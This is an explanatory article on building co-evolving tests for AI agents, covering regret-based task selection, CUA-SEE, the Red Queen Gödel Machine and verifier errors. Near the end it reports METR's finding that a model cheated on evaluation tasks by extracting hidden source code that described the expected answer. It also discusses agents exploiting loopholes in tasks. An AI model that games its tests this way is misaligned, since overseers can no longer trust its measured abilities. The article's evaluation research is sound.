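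Hillis's search would be too expensive to repeat at the same scale with AI agents. His networks attempted at least 655,360 tests in every generation, so at ten cents per attempt, one generation would cost at least $65,000. Kumar and colleagues had a similar problem on a smaller scale, since they had to simulate 317 battles to measure one warrior's generality. A simple statistical model given only the warrior's code explained 46% of the variation in generality. Predictions this accurate could help decide which tasks to run first, but they couldn't replace the runs.

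Tasks and agents also change at different speeds. A language model can write a hundred new tasks in an afternoon, while the agent may stay the same until its next upgrade. Like Cartlidge and Bullock's opponents with three strings, the tasks could soon become so hard that every agent fails them all.

The small games also have clear results. The Core War simulator can always determine which programs are still running, and any program that follows the game's syntax is a legitimate opponent. But in a customer service test, a generated request might contradict itself, or the verifier might reject a correct refund. Kumar and colleagues suggest that their approach could transfer to cybersecurity and drug design, but they didn't test it in either field.

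Most importantly for temporal robustness, the rules of these games never change. A sequence that a network had to sort in generation 10 has the same right answer in generation 5,000, so keeping old tests does no harm. In the shop, the stored answer to an archived task might still be to give a refund on day 20, even after the return window has shrunk to 14 days. Unless someone updates that answer, testing on the archive will favor agents that apply the old policy.

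## How would a co-evolving test for agents be built?

A co-evolving test would run in rounds. Each round looks for changes that give the current agents trouble, and the next begins after developers have had time to improve the agents. For the shop, one round could go as follows:

1. Run a varied group of agents on the current tasks, several times each, and store complete records of what they did.
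2. Propose changed tasks. Each one starts from an existing task and alters something specific, such as a rule, a tool or what the customer wants.
3. Check that each new task is solvable and that its verifier scores it correctly.
4. Select the tasks that serve the purpose of the test, for example those that separate good agents from bad ones.
5. Archive the old tasks, and correct their stored answers if the shop's rules have changed.
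6. Rerun the anchor tasks, so that testers can link the new scores to earlier ones.
7. Test a second group of agents, whose failures played no part in the selection, and report their scores.

Two systems from 2026 contain most of these steps between them. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents*, present CUA-SEE, which rewrites tasks and their verifiers in response to how agents perform. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, describe a search that improves agents together with the programs that judge them. Neither system covers the whole loop:

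| | CUA-SEE | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents do | Operate desktop software | Write code, papers or proofs |
| Do the tasks respond to the agents? | Yes | Mostly not |
| Do the agents change? | No | Yes |
| Do the verifiers change? | Yes | Yes, except for executable tests |
| Do some items stay the same in every round? | No | Yes, for judging the evaluators |
| Agents held out from the selection | Two | None (it holds out tasks instead) |
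| Does the search stay close to likely changes? | No | No |

### Proposing tasks and checking that they are fair

A language model can write the new tasks, but it first has to find out what the environment allows. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025), a challenger agent tries out the available tools before writing a task and a function that checks the result. The challenger is then less likely to write a task that requires a refund no tool can make. The paper uses these tasks for training and acknowledges that they may not match real ones. That is a bigger problem for a test, because its scores should reflect how well agents do real work.

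*Environment Duels* (2026) has language models design text games. Its instructions require that agents be able to find out every rule they need before they make an irreversible decision, which is a good requirement for any changed task. For example, if the shop has cut its return window to 14 days, the agent must be able to look this up before it issues a refund. The instructions also forbid formatting traps and rules aimed at one particular opponent, and the designing model has to consider how well simple strategies would do, such as greedy play or collecting all available information first. But a model can fail to follow its instructions, so a test also needs a check that doesn't rely on the model that wrote the task.

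### Which tasks to select

If designers keep the tasks with the highest failure rate, impossible tasks come out on top. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, avoid this by using regret. Their method, PAIRED, trains three programs at once. An *adversary* builds a maze by placing the walls, the start and the goal. Two agents, the *protagonist* and the *antagonist*, then try to reach the goal. If $U^\theta$ is the reward that an agent earns in maze $\theta$,

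$$\text{regret}(\theta) = U^\theta(\text{antagonist}) - U^\theta(\text{protagonist}).$$

The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase the regret, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. If the adversary builds a maze with no way through, the antagonist and the protagonist both earn nothing, so the regret is zero and the adversary gains nothing. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still gives this as the reason for rewarding the adversary for regret rather than for the protagonist's failure.

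For a test, the protagonist would be the agent under test and the antagonist a reference agent. Here are some invented success rates for the shop:

| Task | Tested agent | Reference agent | Failure rate | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track an order | 90% | 95% | 10% | 5 |
| Make a refund that no tool supports | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Settle a dispute about two orders | 40% | 85% | 60% | 45 |
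| Exchange an item under a new policy | 70% | 30% | 30% | −40 |

Selecting by failure rate would favour the impossible refund, while selecting by regret would favour the dispute, which shows how much better the tested agent could do. A designer who wants to compare the two agents should also keep the exchange, because the tested agent does better than the other agent on it.

Regret depends on how good the reference agent is, so it can miss failures that the reference agent shares with the tested agent. If both believe the same fraudulent story, regret is zero even though a person would have seen through it. Designers can avoid this by separately proving that each task is solvable. On those tasks, the failure rate equals regret against a perfect agent.

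A test also needs to estimate regret differently from PAIRED, which subtracts the protagonist's average reward from the antagonist's best reward to reduce noise in training. Suppose two identical agents each make four attempts at a task, with a 50% chance of success on each attempt. The antagonist succeeds at least once with probability $1-0.5^4 \approx 0.94$, so the expected regret is 0.44 even though neither agent is better. A test should compare the agents' average rewards, or it will collect tasks on which agents are merely inconsistent.

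Regret worked well for training agents to handle new environments. Dennis and colleagues tested their agents in mazes that people had designed, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. In a maze called Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of attempts. Agents whose adversary had only tried to make them fail succeeded in 10%, and agents trained on random mazes never succeeded. *SPADE* (2026) applies the idea to language models. Its reward for designing environments is based on regret, which it estimates using hints. Its largest model gained an average of 8.1 points on reasoning and coding benchmarks that it hadn't trained on. A test could also use hints, by comparing an agent's success on a task with and without a note such as "the refund field has a new name". The PAIRED and SPADE results are about training, and don't show that regret produces better tests.

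### Keeping the search close to plausible drift

A search for difficult tasks can find ones that no customer would ever bring. One remedy, which neither CUA-SEE nor the Red Queen Gödel Machine uses, is to ask for the worst success rate that a limited amount of drift could cause. Let $P$ be the current shares of the task types, $s$ the agent's success rate on each type, and $d$ the total variation distance. The designer looks for

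$$\min_{Q:\; d(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\; \sum Q\,s.$$

The solution is to move a share $\varepsilon$ of the work from the type on which the agent does best to the type on which it does worst. In the shop, the agent succeeds on 90% of order tracking and 40% of disputed refunds, and the mix is 80/20. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the worst mix is 70/30:

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.75.$$

So the success rate could fall from 80% to 75%. If the drift can also add a new type of task on which the agent always fails, then in the worst case these tasks replace 10 percentage points of order tracking, and the success rate falls to $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 71\%$.

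The shop can choose $\varepsilon$ from its own records. If the mix has never moved by more than 0.1 between one quarter and the next, 0.1 is a reasonable choice for the coming quarter, though the mix could move further. The designer should also rerun the types with the lowest success rates before relying on the result. If the agent's true success rate is 80% on each of 20 types and the designer runs each type 25 times, the lowest of the 20 results will be about 65% on average, by chance alone.

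This budget doesn't cover changes to rules and tools. For those, the designer could list the kinds of change the shop has made before and multiply the loss from each by how often it occurs. If developers rename a field in 30% of months and this lowers the agent's score by 10 points, the expected loss is 3 points a month. If they merge two tools in 2% of months and this lowers the score by 40 points, the expected loss is 0.8 points a month, so the test should include more tasks with renamed fields. It may still need a few with merged tools, since a shop could find it hard to survive a month with a 40-point fall.

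### CUA-SEE: tasks and verifiers that change together

Computer-use agents operate ordinary programs, such as a browser or a spreadsheet, through mouse and keyboard actions. Wang and colleagues took 100 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for such agents, and revised each one over four rounds. Five agents attempted every version, with a limit of 50 steps. The results of Kimi-K2.6, Seed-2.1-Pro and Gemini-3.5-Flash influenced the revisions, while those of Qwen-3.7-Plus and GPT-5.5 did not.

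CUA-SEE begins each round with the records of the previous one. It sets aside runs where the test environment broke down, then sorts the tasks by whether all agents find them easy, all find them hard, or the agents differ. GPT-5.5 then writes new versions that are harder or use more of the software's functions. Each new version must keep the old one's central demand and have a single recognisable result. CUA-SEE also rejects versions that would take more than 85% of the permitted steps.

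The verifier changes along with the task. CUA-SEE splits the new instruction into requirements and links each one to a check on the program's state. It keeps, modifies or removes old checks and adds new ones. In the shop, if a task changed from a cash refund to store credit, the check on the order number would stay and the check on the payment would change.

Two agents then audit each other's work. One independently produces a correctly finished state and looks for missing or unnecessary checks. The other judges whether that state satisfies the instruction, without seeing how the first produced it. The verifier must accept the finished state and reject both the starting state and examples with deliberate errors. If the verifier can't observe a requirement, CUA-SEE records the gap and may still use the task.

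Averaged over the five agents, the results were:

| | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 77.6 | 60.6 | 59.7 | 54.0 | 47.5 |
| Tasks completed in full (%) | 77.6 | 35.8 | 31.8 | 23.0 | 16.4 |
| Steps | 19.5 | 27.4 | 32.7 | 37.4 | 39.3 |

The first drop is hard to interpret because the original tasks used OSWorld's verifiers, whereas the later rounds used CUA-SEE's. From round 1 to round 4, the three agents that influenced the tasks lost between 11 and 17 points, and the two held-out agents lost 12 and 13. This is good evidence that the later tasks were harder in general and didn't just exploit the first three agents' weaknesses. However, GPT-5.5 isn't a clean control because it also wrote the tasks and verifiers.

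Some of the difficulty may come from the step limit. Qwen-3.7-Plus used 47.1 of its 50 steps on average in round 4, so at least 71% of its runs took more than 40 steps. An agent that works correctly but slowly would fail many of these tasks.

The harder tasks also didn't separate the agents better overall. The best and worst agents were 21 points apart on the original tasks and about 10 points apart in round 4. Wang and colleagues report that "boundary informativeness" rose to 69.7 out of 100, but this measure is highest when the agents' average score on a task is 50%, whether or not the agents differ. They also found that the ranking of agents can reverse within a single program, by 20 to 37 points. But each program has only 7 to 18 tasks, so some of these reversals could be due to chance.

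To check the verifiers, people judged 400 of Kimi-K2.6's runs and agreed with the verifier on 84.0% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.640 (1 would be perfect). Agreement rose from 81% to 89% over the rounds, but the share of runs that passed fell from 41% to 19%, and people and the verifier agree more often by chance when most runs fail. If people passed about as many runs as the verifier did, kappa rose only from about 0.61 to 0.64. The remaining errors are large compared with the scores. If every disagreement in round 4 was a correct result that the verifier rejected, Kimi-K2.6 completed 30% of the tasks, not 19%.

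Writing the tasks cost more than writing the verifiers, mainly because GPT-5.5 first had to read a lot of shared material. Running the agents also became more expensive. Kimi-K2.6 read about 103,000 tokens per original task and 364,000 per task in round 4. Running all five agents once on the 100 tasks of round 4 took about 160 million input tokens in total. Running each task three times to filter out chance failures would triple that.

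CUA-SEE can also build a separate series of tasks for a single agent. Each new task requires more of the same ability if the agent succeeded at the last one, and less if it failed. A shop could learn, for example, that its agent handles returns of up to six items but not twelve. These tasks are useful for repairing an agent but unsuitable for comparing it with others, because each agent gets its own test.

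CUA-SEE is adaptive rather than co-evolving, because the agents never change. The software doesn't change either, so a falling score doesn't measure how an agent copes with drift.

### Changing the evaluator without mixing up the scores

In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the agents do change. Each is a collection of prompts and code that a language model edits to produce new versions. The same collection includes an *evaluator*, which reviews code, grades proofs or judges papers. Improving both at once makes scores from different times hard to compare. If the evaluator becomes stricter in March, an agent it scores in April will look worse than an equally good one it scored in February.

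Iacob and colleagues therefore keep the evaluator fixed for a period they call an *epoch*. At the end of each epoch, the machine picks the next evaluator by comparing candidates on anchor items with known correct verdicts, such as proofs that people have graded. If it picks a new evaluator, it deletes all scores that depended on the old one and rescores agents as the search returns to them. It keeps the results of ordinary software tests because they stay valid. Without the deletions, replacing the evaluator hardly changed the ranking of agents, so a better evaluator would have had little effect.

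The machine compares candidates by a cautious estimate of their accuracy rather than by the raw share of correct verdicts. For a candidate with $S$ correct and $F$ wrong verdicts, the estimate is the value that its true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability under a $\text{Beta}(1+S, 1+F)$ distribution. An evaluator that is right on 9 of 10 items gets about 64%, and one right on 80 of 100 gets about 73%. The second ranks higher because ten items are too few to establish that the first is better.

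The standard can also change between epochs. In the paper-writing experiment, the machine collected AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted and gave new reviewers credit for rejecting them. These papers made up a quarter of a reviewer's score, and the anchor items made up the rest.

Iacob and colleagues prove how far an evaluator's score can fall when the standard changes. Let $Q_j(e)$ be the true score of evaluator $e$ in epoch $j$. Suppose every estimate is within $\eta$ of the true score, and the new standard changes no evaluator's score by more than $\delta$. The chosen evaluator has an estimate at least as high as the old one's. Each of the two estimates may be off by $\eta$, so its true score under the old standard is at most $2\eta$ lower. The new standard can then take away at most another $\delta$:

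$$Q_{j+1}(e_{j+1}) \ge Q_j(e_j) - 2\eta - \delta.$$

If estimates are accurate to 3 points and the standard moves scores by up to 5, the loss is at most 11 points. The same argument applies to a shop choosing between agents. If only the task mix changes, by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, then $\delta$ is also at most $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and success rates known to within 3 points, the chosen agent will do at most 16 points worse after the drift than the current agent does now. The bound is less useful when rules or tools change, since nobody knows $\delta$ in advance. It is also loose in the paper-writing experiment, where replacing the whole pool could in principle move a score by 25 points.

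### Did better evaluators produce better agents?

The main coding result comes from a small test. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the machine's coding agent succeeded on 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for an agent from a similar search with a fixed evaluator. The result comes from only one search per method, and the machine used 587 million tokens before it created its best agent, compared with 429 million for the other search.

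It's also doubtful that the evolving reviewer guided the search to this agent. Every reviewer before the last one accepted 82% to 100% of the code changes that failed the tests. The best agent appeared while these reviewers were in use, although the last reviewer may have affected the agent's selection at the end. The last reviewer was the first that could tell good code from bad. On code changes that both it and an earlier reviewer judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones, while the earlier reviewer accepted 85%. But it also accepted only 47% of the correct ones, compared with 89% for the earlier reviewer.

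The experiments with papers show more clearly why a fixed evaluator is a problem. In a run where the reviewer was never replaced, it ended up accepting all 75 of the writing agent's validation papers, so it could no longer guide improvement. With the pool of AI-written papers, the machine found a reviewer that accepted about 30% of the AI-written papers and about 30% of the human ones. But its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 88% for the best reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search. Nobody checked whether the AI-written papers deserved to be rejected. If a shop treated a refund as suspicious whenever its last verifier had approved it, the shop could easily end up refusing honest customers.

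Iacob and colleagues warn that the anchor limits what their method can achieve. Evaluators can drift from one epoch to the next if the anchor is weak, noisy or biased, and even with a good anchor, they stay accurate but can't get beyond the judgments it contains. Anchors can also go out of date, like archived tasks. If the shop's return window changes, the shop has to correct the affected anchor items before comparing verifiers, and the corrected anchor is then a new standard.

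### When the verifier is wrong

Scoring is the weakest part of the loop. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended mostly on how METR counted such runs:

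| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The first figure follows METR's usual practice, but it depends on detecting the cheating. METR also believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so two careful testers could get different results.

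A co-evolving test would make such errors more common, because it searches for unusual results. Suppose 80 of 1,000 proposed tasks show a real advantage for the reference agent, with a regret of 50 points each. Another 20 have a loophole that only the reference agent exploits, which gives them a regret of 100 each. If the designer keeps the 40 tasks with the highest regret, half of them will have loopholes. Proving that the tasks are solvable doesn't rule out loopholes, because a task can have both a proper solution and a loophole.

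Replacing the verifier can also look like drift. Suppose an agent really succeeds on 80% of tasks, and both the old and the new verifier accept 5% of wrong results. If the old one rejects 2% of correct results and the new one 12%, the measured success rate falls from 79% to 71% although neither the agent nor the shop has changed. The designer can detect this by scoring the same stored runs with both verifiers. For tasks whose requirements haven't changed, any difference must come from the verifiers.

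People should also check a sample of runs in every round, including runs that the verifier passed. A customer who was wrongly denied a refund will probably complain, but one who was refunded too much may not, so the shop can't rely on complaints to find both kinds of error.
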